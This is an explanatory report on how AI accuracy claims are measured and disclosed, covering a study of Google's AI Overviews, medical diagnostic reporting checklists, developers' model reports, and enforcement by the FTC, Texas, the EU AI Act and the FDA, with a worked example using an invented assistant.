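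Google is right that SimpleQA contains errors. When its researchers built SimpleQA Verified, they raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.4 points just by fixing answers and grading rules. If the answer key were wrong on 3% of Oumi's 1,609 questions, and Google's summaries were right on all of those, the true accuracy would be 94.5% and about a third of the reported mistakes would disappear. The reduction could be smaller, since Google's search could lead Gemini to the same mistaken web page that misled the question's author.

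Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points of each other on the two versions, and asks whether Oumi should have used a test built by Google. Neither answer is very good. The scores are close partly because Google's researchers removed easy questions as well as bad ones, and three points is a lot when only nine are in dispute. Oumi already had summaries for the questions in SimpleQA Verified, so it could have settled most of this without new searches by grading those summaries against the corrected answers.

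The objection about real searches is also correct, though limited. Every SimpleQA question has one short answer that doesn't change. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's advertising documentation describes the searches that trigger a summary as ones with no single right answer, which is nearly the opposite. Xu and colleagues saw the same tendency in practice, with summaries appearing for 84.3% of trending searches that began with "how" but only 47.9% of those that began with "who".

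Google hasn't shown that its summaries do better on real searches. SimpleQA's questions are hard for a model working from memory, but The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that OpenAI designed them for models without internet access. They may be rather easy with a search engine, because they are clearly worded and someone has already found the answers online. The Times opened its article with a real search that went wrong, in which a man in Toronto asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google replied that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a news story about it. SimpleQA came out in 2024, before Hogan died, so it can't test a case like that.

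Health questions can make Google look better or worse than 9%, depending on what counts as an error. Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 of them to Google in September 2026, taken from HealthBench, and had GPT-4.1 grade the summaries against criteria written by physicians. On a general check for factual errors, which applied to 861 summaries, 6.6% failed. For 2,065 summaries the physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those contained one. (These questions averaged 44 words, much longer than most searches.)

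The complaint about AI grading AI is the weakest of the three, because GPT-5 had the answer key and only had to compare answers with it. Webb responds that the practice is universal, including at Google, which is true but doesn't make any particular judge accurate. He gives no error rate for the grading, and in describing the hand check he calls the grader GPT-4 instead of GPT-5. The complaint is stronger against the support figures, because there was no key for those.

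### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The Times didn't explain how it got from 91% to tens of millions of errors an hour. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a calculation and its inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Searches a year | 5 trillion | Reported total, rounded |
| Searches that show a summary | 50% | Assumed |
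| Summaries that are wrong | 9% | Measured on SimpleQA, assumed for all other searches |

Multiplying them gives 225 billion wrong summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. TechSpot got 57 million an hour from the same study, which is what you get if every search shows a summary and one in ten is wrong.

The 50% looks too high. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found a summary on 13.7% of them. Rijo cites a similar figure, 13.14%, from the marketing-software firm Semrush, but adds that it has since risen. Neither figure is the true share for all Google searches. Half of the trending searches were about sport, where summaries are rare, while summaries appeared on 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions.

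The next table gives the number of wrong summaries per hour, in millions, under different assumptions. The 2% and 20% error rates are invented to show how much the number depends on the error rate.

| Searches that show a summary | 2% wrong | 9% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 1.6 | 7.0 | 15.6 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 25.7 | 57.1 |

The plausible range therefore runs from under two million to more than fifty million. "Tens of millions" is possible, but the study didn't measure it. The total also reflects Google's size more than the quality of its summaries, so it doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust the summary on the screen. Even if only one summary in a thousand were wrong, summaries on half of all searches would still produce 285,000 errors an hour.

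### What would settle it

Google has published related figures, but they don't measure how often AI Overviews are accurate. Rijo reports that in May 2024, after a summary had suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, Google's head of Search said that summaries broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million of the unique queries where they appeared. But a summary can give a wrong date without breaking those policies. The Times also cited a test in which Google found Gemini 3 wrong 28% of the time, but the model was working without search, and Google says AI Overviews are more accurate.

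In July 2026 the computer scientist David Bader complained to Ortiz that Google hadn't published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data. In November Google released *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which explains how it chooses the pages it links to and how it checks that responses and links are accurate (Schwartz, 2026). Beyond an explanation, Xu and colleagues want performance targets for each category of search and access for independent auditors.

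Google could make the missing measurement at little expense by drawing 1,000 summaries at random from those it had shown to users and having independent experts check them by hand. If 5% were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points, small enough to tell a rate of 2% from one of 9%. Health or legal searches would need their own samples. Google could also use its logs to replace the assumed 50% with a measured figure, and a record of the text given to Gemini would show how many of the "unsupported" claims had a source. Google would have to repeat the exercise when it changed models. It launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, three months after Oumi's second round.

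Researchers could also use such a sample to test whether people would do any better without the summaries, since ordinary web pages contain mistakes too. The Decoder raises this question, but Oumi didn't test it. If a second group of people tried to answer the same 1,000 searches from the links alone, their error rate would show whether 9% is worse than what the summaries replaced.

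## What must be disclosed for an accuracy claim to be interpretable?

The 91% figure for AI Overviews meant little until readers knew which questions Oumi had asked, how many had dropped out and what had graded the answers. Medical researchers used to leave out the same kinds of detail when they published the accuracy of a diagnostic test. In 2003 a group of researchers and journal editors drew up STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), a list of what every such study should report.

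### The medical checklists

Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, set out the current list of 30 items. For an accuracy claim, these matter most:

- **Patients.** Researchers report who was eligible, where and when they found them, and whether they took every eligible patient in turn, a random sample or whoever was convenient. They also report how severe the disease was in the ill patients and what the other patients had instead.
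- **Reference standard.** They describe it in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, explain why they chose it, and state whether the people applying it already knew the new test's result.
- **Results.** They print the two-by-two table with confidence intervals for the accuracy figures, and explain what they did with unclear or missing results.

The table lets a doctor recalculate a test's accuracy for a different prevalence. The accuracy also depends on whether researchers count unclear results, just as an AI's accuracy depends on whether they count the questions it declined to answer.

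*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the list to cover AI systems that diagnose disease. It has 40 items, of which 14 are new and four modified, according to *AUDIT-AI*. One new item requires researchers to state whether their data match the distribution of the condition in the patients the system is meant for, which addresses the spectrum effect. Another covers any analysis of the system's errors. One research team filled in a copy, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for a study of sound recordings and left the spaces for error analysis and sample size blank, so an editor can at least see what is missing.

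Two more checklists cover language models in medicine. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist with 50 sub-items. Researchers who follow it report the model's version, the prompts and settings, the distribution of the test data and, for closed models, the date they ran the model. For most kinds of generated text, they also report the types of error and, if grading takes judgement, how well the graders agreed.

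*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, which covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Under CHART, researchers should state where their questions came from, the date and city in which they asked them, and whether they started a new chat for each question. They should also report whether the graders knew which chatbot had written an answer, how wrong answers differed from the reference standard, and which answers could do harm. But CHART has no item for the mix of questions that patients ask, which is different from the source of the study's questions.

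### Whether the checklists worked

Reporting has improved since STARD, though not by much. Bossuyt and colleagues put the average gain after the 2003 version at 1.4 items per study. The journal *European Radiology* began encouraging authors to use the list in 2017, and Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, found that its papers went from 15.1 items out of 29 in 2015 to 16.3 in 2019. (They left out one item that they couldn't score.)

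Its rival *Radiology* went further and made checklists compulsory in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023) found in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* that *Radiology* papers reported an average of 2.2 more checklist items over the same years. If the two journals did not differ in other ways, the requirement may have added about one item, though the effect was very uneven.

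| Share of *Radiology* papers that reported | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A diagram of how many patients entered and left the study | 38% | 96% |
| Whether patients were consecutive, random or convenient | 56% | 93% |
| How severe the disease was | 90% | 85% |
| Whether the reference graders knew the test result | 26% | 37% |
| What happened to unclear results | 28% | 22% |
| The two-by-two table | 5% | 11% |

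A two-by-two table is as easy for an editor to check for as a diagram, but only three of the 27 papers from 2019 included the table. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* reports that its reviewers tried to rebuild missing tables from other numbers, but many studies hadn't published enough of them.

The pattern is similar in other fields. In heart imaging, *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* reports that after STARD was introduced, adherence to it rose from 62% to 79% for CT but stayed at 72% for SPECT, another type of scan. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* covers 21,041 reports of clinical trials and finds that reporting has improved steadily but incompletely since the introduction of CONSORT, an older checklist.

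Studies of language models often omit basic details about how the model was tested. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology papers published up to the end of 2024. Only 28% gave the exact version of the model, 36% the date of access and 23% the number of times the researchers had asked each question. The share with full prompts fell from 52% to 30% after the TRIPOD-LLM reporting checklist first appeared online in July 2024. This is hardly a fair test of the checklist, because the journal version came out in January 2025, after the review period ended.

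### What AI developers report

The nearest thing to STARD for general-purpose AI is the model card, a document that a developer publishes with a model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short summaries of what a model is for, how its developer tested it and how its performance differs between groups of people or conditions. Developers of leading models now publish cards that can run to hundreds of pages, but each company decides what to include.

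Burnell and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2023 that researchers should break scores down by features of the questions and, wherever possible, release the result for every question. Anyone could then regroup the questions, look for patterns in the errors or reweight the score. For a diagnostic test, the equivalent would be publishing every patient's result along with the two-by-two table.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) provides a checklist for developers' reports on dangerous capabilities, written for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It covers the number and format of the questions, an example question, the grading, the exact model version, the number of runs, the margin of error and a comparison with human experts. It leaves out the mix of tasks in real use, the severity of errors and the model's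 confidence. Those omissions are reasonable for these tests, because the concern is whether a model can do something at all rather than how often ordinary users get a right answer.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is a rare audit of what developers disclose. It applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met in at least one report and seven were met in none. No report gave an example question or fully explained how the developer had got the best performance out of the model. On the test it documented best, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria, the Opus report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report five of 19.

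All three auditors helped write STREAM, but two of them usually scored each test independently, and the companies could object before publication. The reports date from the spring of 2025, before STREAM existed, so the audit can't show whether STREAM has changed anything.

A missing detail about a test can change the conclusion readers draw from its scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test about solving problems in virology labs, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct option per question. When the test's makers ran the harder version they recommend, in which a model has to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

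NIST's January 2026 draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers choosing and running a benchmark, and analysing and reporting the results, including their uncertainty. Following it should make a benchmark score more trustworthy, but even a perfectly run benchmark can't show what people ask in real life. McCaslin and colleagues describe proposals for "Audit Cards" that record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the evaluators' access to data and computing power and whether anyone independent reviewed the work.

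| | Mix of questions | Types of error | Reliability of a particular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD 2015 | Patients tested, by severity | False positives and false negatives | Predictive values, from the two-by-two table |
| STARD-AI | The same, plus the match with intended patients | The same, plus any error analysis | The same |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Distribution of the test data | Yes, for most generated text | Only cut-offs, for sorting tasks |
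| CHART | Source of the questions | Yes, including harmful answers | No |
| Model cards, as proposed | Test data and intended use | Error rates by group | By group, not by confidence |
| Results for every question | Readers can reweight the test | Readers can look for themselves | Only if confidence is included |
| STREAM | Number, format and an example | No | No |

### A minimum disclosure

None of the checklists in the table gives a chatbot user everything needed to interpret "91% accurate". The list below combines these checklists with the evidence on how scores go wrong, but no standards body has adopted it.

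1. Where the test questions came from, and how many there were of each kind.
2. The mix of questions in real use, over a stated period.
3. Right, wrong and declined answers for each kind of question, with margins of error.
4. The share of answers with a serious error, including a dangerous omission.
5. How often answers are right at each level of confidence the user can see.
6. How often the result changes when the same question is asked again.
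7. How often the graders are wrong, or at least how often they disagree.
8. The exact system tested, its settings and tools, and the dates.

The last item should describe the product people use. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a locked version of a model, since one that its maker keeps updating may change during the test. But test results for a locked version are of little use to customers who can't buy it.

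The maker of an invented assistant, which marks each answer "sure" or "unsure", advertises it as 91% accurate. The maker drew 2,000 test questions at random, within each topic, from those users asked in October. To find the mix of topics in real use, it automatically sorted 500,000 October conversations. A specialist graded every answer, and a second specialist regraded 300 and disagreed on nine, or 3%. The maker tested version 4.2 from 2 to 6 November, with web search on and default settings. An error counts as serious if it could lose the user money, harm their health or deprive them of a legal right.

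| | Everyday facts | Recent events | Health | Tax and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Test questions | 800 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Right (95% margin, in points) | 95% (±1.5) | 86% (±3.4) | 82% (±3.8) | 70% (±4.5) |
| Wrong | 3% | 9% | 8% | 18% |
| Declined | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Serious errors, as a share of all questions | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
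| "Sure" answers that are right | 98% | 95% | 96% | 90% |
| "Unsure" answers that are right | 73% | 74% | 71% | 66% |
| Same grade on all five runs | 96% | 88% | 87% | 74% |

Someone with a tax question can ignore the 91%. The assistant will decline about one such question in eight, and when it answers, it is right about 80% of the time (70 ÷ 88). If it is "sure", that rises to 90%, which is still too low for filling in a tax return without checking. The same label on an everyday fact means 98%, which most people would reasonably accept without checking. Asking a tax question several times is also worthwhile, because for about a quarter of them five runs don't all get the same grade, though five matching answers could still all be wrong.

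A regulator would start by checking the advertised accuracy. Weighting the accuracy on each topic by its share of real use gives 66.5 + 12.9 + 8.2 + 3.5 = 91.1%, so the claim is fair for the October mix. The plain average over the 2,000 test questions is 85.6%. The claim would not be fair on a page that sells the assistant as a tax adviser.

The regulator would then consider harm. The table implies about 6,500 serious errors per million questions, of which 2,500 concern tax, although tax makes up only 5% of use. Tax may still not be the best place to intervene, because the figure for everyday facts rests on just two serious errors in 800 questions. The true rate could be as high as 0.9%, and everyday facts would then produce 6,300 serious errors per million questions instead of 1,750, more than tax. A sensible regulator would ask for a larger sample of everyday questions before deciding.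 It might also ask for better grading, because the specialists' 3% disagreement is as large as the whole error rate on everyday facts.

### Publishing what people ask

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published some breakdown of what people use their models for, even though companies might be expected to guard this information more closely than the other items.

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used language models to sort a large sample of ChatGPT messages by topic, so that no researcher had to read them. Practical guidance made up 29% of messages, looking for information 24% and writing 24%. Anthropic built a similar tool, Clio, which groups conversations and drops any group too small to protect the people in it. Using Clio, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) that 37% of the conversations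 they matched to work tasks concerned computing and mathematics.

Programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. The categories don't match exactly, but the gap is so wide that one benchmark average can't describe both products.

These studies show that companies can publish aggregate usage data, but the studies don't yet provide what the table above does. Their topics are broad, they don't measure difficulty, and neither company attached error rates to the usage shares. The shares also go out of date; writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in one year. OpenAI's system cards describe its factual tests as representative of real conversations, so the company presumably has most of what it would need to publish usage shares and error rates together.

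### Secrecy and privacy

Given those studies, trade secrecy is a weak reason for a company to withhold the share of use that falls under each broad topic. It is a better reason to withhold the hidden instructions the company gives its model, or a detailed breakdown of how its business customers use it. McCaslin and colleagues propose a workable arrangement for details that would be dangerous to publish. The developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. The same arrangement could cover commercial secrets.

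Privacy is a strong objection to publishing conversations but hardly a reason to withhold totals. It also makes building a test from real questions harder. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, written for companies by three Google researchers (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025), recommends test questions that mimic what users send, but warns that privacy rules may limit the use of users' data. User feedback is no substitute, because people mostly report bad experiences. Questions written by another model avoid the privacy problem but may be too clear and complete, as the simulated patients were in Bean and colleagues' trial.

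### Gaming

If developers publish their test questions, the questions end up in training data and the scores stop meaning much. This is a valid objection to the most ambitious form of Burnell's proposal, but developers can partly avoid the problem. They can publish the result and topic of each question without its text, or keep the test private and release one example, which Reed and colleagues think would preserve most of the benefit of secrecy.

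Developers can also game disclosure rules. A developer that has to report accuracy by topic can choose the topics. If the developer of the invented assistant merged tax with everyday facts and called the result "practical questions", the accuracy on the October mix would be 93%, and the 70% would no longer appear. A developer can also test many versions of a model and report only the best. McCaslin and colleagues note that this has happened with general benchmarks. Both are harder to do if someone else sets the topics, and if the developer has to register its plan before the test and report every version it tried. Without such rules, a detailed table could mislead people more than a single number, because people are more likely to trust it.

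### Cost and small samples

Rudd and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of questions a test needs:

n = z² × m(1 − m) ÷ ε²

Here m is the expected score, ε is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A model that scores about 90% needs 385 questions for a margin of three points. Reaching that margin on each of twenty topics would take 7,700 questions. At ten minutes of expert time per answer, that is about 1,300 hours, before any repeats. Halving the margin would quadruple the work. Judge models can reduce the expert time if people check enough of their grades.

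For a company with hundreds of millions of users, 1,300 hours is a trivial expense. For a start-up or a university group, it may be more than the whole evaluation budget, and the expense recurs for everyone when the model changes. The objection therefore holds for small developers and for minor updates, where three or four topics could reasonably be enough. A checklist's length can also be a drawback. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of such checklists, lists STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its use.

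Small samples make accuracy scores imprecise. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a margin of about six points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. If a model scores 90% on one topic and 80% on another, with 100 questions each, the 10-point gap has a margin of about 10 points either way. And if its true accuracy were 90% on all of 20 such topics, the lowest score would usually be about 84% by chance alone, which readers could mistake for a real weakness.

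Small samples within topics are a good reason to print margins of error and to use a few large topics instead of many tiny ones, but they don't justify reporting the average alone. If a 2,000-question benchmark has only 20 tax questions, its average tells readers no more about accuracy on tax than a breakdown would, and it hides how little is known.

### Readers who want one number

Most people will never read a nine-row table, and it is unrealistic to design a disclosure as if they might. People understand probabilities better as natural frequencies (counts out of a definite group, such as "10 out of 1,000 people") than as percentages of percentages. McDowell and Jacobs pooled the experiments on this in 2017 and found that, on average, 4% of people solved problems like the cancer-screening one when given percentages, compared with 24% when given natural frequencies.

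That is a sixfold improvement, but three quarters of people still got the answer wrong. AI companies should therefore report how often a "sure" answer is wrong, so that users don't have to work it out from accuracy and a likelihood ratio.

Fact boxes do this for medicines, using a small table to show how many people out of a group a drug helps and how many it harms. In a randomized trial published in 2009 by Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, 68% of people who saw fact boxes for two heartburn drugs chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual small print from the advertisements. Here is a fact box for the invented assistant.

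| | Everyday facts | Tax and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Out of 100 questions, it gets right | 95 | 70 |
| It gets wrong | 3 | 18 |
| It gets seriously wrong | fewer than 1 | 5 |
| It doesn't answer | 2 | 12 |
| Out of 100 "sure" answers, wrong | 2 | 10 |

Nobody has tested a box like this on chatbot users, and people asking a quick question may ignore it as they ignore most warnings. The assistant could shorten it further by identifying the topic and showing only the line that applies. For example, it would print "about 10 in 100 answers like this are wrong" under a confident answer about inheritance tax. The reader would still see a single number, but it would be more useful than 91%.

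## What do regulators require and enforce?

No US or EU regulator sets a minimum accuracy for general-purpose chatbots, and few laws require a company to publish an accuracy figure. Most legal action so far has targeted companies that advertised a figure they couldn't support.

### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector of AI-written text to marketers, students and other writers. It advertised 98% or 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots, and claimed the training material included blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

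The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive advertising, disputed both claims. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway, not Workado, had built the detector's model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and its name included the word "academic". Workado took its accuracy figure from tests on academic text and never tested the detector on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted.

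*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (Sivesind and Winje) gives the students' results for abstracts, and the complaint gives their results for non-academic text. The specificities below are calculated, assuming that half of each test was human-written and that both of the complaint's figures come from the same test.

| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
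| Sensitivity (AI-written text flagged) | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| Specificity (human text cleared) | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% |

This is the spectrum effect, as with CEA. The students' detector performed very well on ChatGPT's abstracts but missed nearly half of the other AI-written text. If the calculated figures are right, the rate at which it labelled human writing as AI-written hardly rose. Plausibly, it had learned what ChatGPT's abstracts look like and classified almost everything else as human-written.

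The 53% is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it caught. The FTC described it as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and one of its officials called the product no better than a coin toss. According to the complaint, accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5% at best. A coin toss would also flag half of all human writing, whereas this detector seems to have flagged about 4%. If half the texts were AI-written, a flag would be right about 93% of the time and an all-clear only 67% of the time. The coin-toss comparison is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether a detector will catch AI-written copy, one of the uses Workado advertised, but it would mislead a teacher about what a flag means.

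Even the 74.5% may not match the accuracy customers got. The students' other training data consisted of introductions to Wikipedia articles, so their non-academic test probably did too, and marketing copy could be easier or harder than those introductions.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and FTC commissioners approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* includes no fine. For 20 years, any claim Workado makes about how well its products detect AI content must not be misleading, and the company must already have "competent and reliable evidence" for it, meaning tests or studies that qualified people conducted objectively using methods their profession accepts. Workado also had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must file compliance reports. Each later violation could cost up to $53,088.

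The order's record-keeping rules come closest to the lessons of diagnostic testing. For any test it relies on, Workado must keep records of where the data came from, how many items each class had, how it avoided overlap with the training data, and why the mix suits the expected uses. It must also keep any two-by-two tables, which the order calls confusion matrices.

Customers may not see any of this. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a requirement that Workado post a statement of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such requirement, although one clause still refers to the provision by title. Two advocacy groups asked for independent testing of the detector, and one also wanted Workado to publish how well it worked. The FTC declined, saying the order already offered enough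 protection.

The order doesn't specify a sample size or a minimum accuracy either. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the standard of evidence for AI performance claims as still developing, but expects it to require information about both training and testing.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patient records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement over the claims. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that his office had found the figures "likely inaccurate" and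 thought they might have deceived hospitals, at least four of which used the software.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figures. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*), it complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which concerned only how it reported hallucination rates and did not mention safety. It also pointed out, fairly, that the industry has no shared system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries. That gives a company a reason to explain what it means by "severe".

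Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, well over the roughly 300,000 that the 3/n rule requires for such a claim. But a physician checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company selects summaries at random, a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews the flagged ones. This has the same weakness as doing biopsies only on patients who test positive, because nobody counts the errors the second AI misses. If the second AI catches one severe hallucination in five, a true rate of 5 in 100,000 will look like 1 in 100,000. Pieces could estimate the catch rate by planting known errors in summaries, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

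None of this shows that the advertised rate was wrong. Paxton's office didn't answer Healthcare Dive's questions about how it had investigated, so outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right.

The agreement carries no financial penalty and lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to end it after one. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must clearly state what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. It must also tell customers what data or models it used to train the product, what the product is for, its known limitations, and which kinds of misuse make errors more likely. Workado doesn't have to disclose its method, and neither settlement requires an independent check of the figures.

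### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC (2026) has continued to pursue false claims about AI. In August it finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over a marketing service called "Active Listening". The dispute was about whether the firms offered the AI-powered service they described, and it involved no accuracy figure. Such cases are easier to prove than a case about whether a claimed accuracy of 98% should have been 75%.

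The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the Federal Register still listed as a proposal at the end of August, is more ambitious and uses "accuracy" in a different sense. It concerns companies that deliberately steer a model's answers. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, the FTC's theory is that AI companies have suggested, openly or by implication, that they design their systems to be accurate and objective, so a company may deceive users if it secretly designs a system to serve an ideological or other aim. The FTC would apply this theory even to a company trying to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act, unless the company told users what it was doing.

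Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* describes the statement as a guide to how the FTC would apply its existing test for deception, written in response to a December 2025 presidential order. The statement wouldn't be a binding rule. Hallucinations wouldn't automatically break the law, according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law*. A chatbot that was wrong 40% of the time could therefore comply, as long as nobody had steered it towards its mistakes and its maker hadn't exaggerated its reliability.

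Groups with different politics objected. The digital-rights organization EFF (2026) argues that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that it has no authority to override state AI laws this way. The free-market R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) shares the FTC's dislike of a patchwork of state laws but opposes federal policing of what AI systems write. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), from ZwillGen, another law firm, argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build these systems and what "accurate" means for them.

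The Workado case hardly raises these problems. The company chose the 98% figure, and whether a person or ChatGPT wrote an abstract is a matter of fact. The FTC didn't have to settle any disputed question to find that the evidence for the figure came from the wrong kind of text.

### The European Union's duty to declare accuracy

The EU's AI Act requires companies to state an accuracy figure for some systems, whether or not they advertise one. These "high-risk" systems include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams, as well as AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices.

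Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. If Workado's detector had been a high-risk system, the company would have had to warn buyers in the instructions that the detector was much less accurate on non-academic writing.

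But the Act leaves the most important choices to the company. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy, name a metric or require the test questions to match the customer's cases. If 94% of applicants are unsuitable, the maker of a hiring tool could declare 94% accuracy, but a tool that rejected everyone would achieve the same score. A regulator could reasonably object that accuracy isn't an appropriate measure here, but the Act doesn't specify which measure would be.

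Technical standards are supposed to fill in these details. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

Partly because of that delay, EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to start that August. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

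Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document how they built and tested a model, give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents and test for and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with making weapons. None of these duties includes telling the public how often a model answers correctly.

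Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand a developer's documents and test results, run its own evaluations of a model, order changes to the model or its withdrawal from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has these powers to check compliance with the Act, which sets no accuracy duty for general-purpose models, so it can't fine a developer merely because its model is often wrong about tax.

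Both sets of rules apply when a company turns a general-purpose chatbot into a high-risk product. A recruitment firm that sells a chatbot for ranking applicants becomes responsible for declaring its accuracy, even if the chatbot's developer never measured how well it ranks them. This is sensible because only the firm knows which jobs and applicants the tool will handle, but a small firm may struggle to measure its accuracy.

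### How the FDA tests a diagnostic device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device for a particular intended use, meaning what the device does, for which patients, and who uses it. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), by Chen, Lu and Simonetti of the FDA, describes good practice for testing diagnostic AI.

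The test patients should represent the people the device is for, including the full range of disease severity. None of them should appear in the training data, and ideally they should come from different hospitals in different places, because splitting one hospital's records into a training half and a testing half tends to overstate the model's performance. The developer fixes the analysis plan and locks the software before anyone sees the test data. Whoever interprets the device's output doesn't know the reference diagnosis, and whoever makes the reference diagnosis doesn't know the device's output. Developers then report sensitivity, specificity, predictive values or likelihood ratios with confidence intervals, and check whether performance differs between subgroups.

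Chen and colleagues also explain how a device can improve its results by refusing difficult cases. They imagine two phone apps that use the same algorithm to detect a skin disease, but one rejects more photographs as too poor to read. Suppose 100 people with the disease use each app.

| | Strict app | Lenient app |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs rejected | 20 | 5 |
| Cases detected | 76 | 80 |
| Sensitivity on accepted photographs | 95% | 84% |
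| Sensitivity if every rejection counts as a miss | 76% | 80% |

The strict app looks 11 points better but finds four fewer cases. Chen and colleagues recommend also reporting the number of rejections and the worst-case figures. Evaluations of a chatbot that declines hard questions should do the same.

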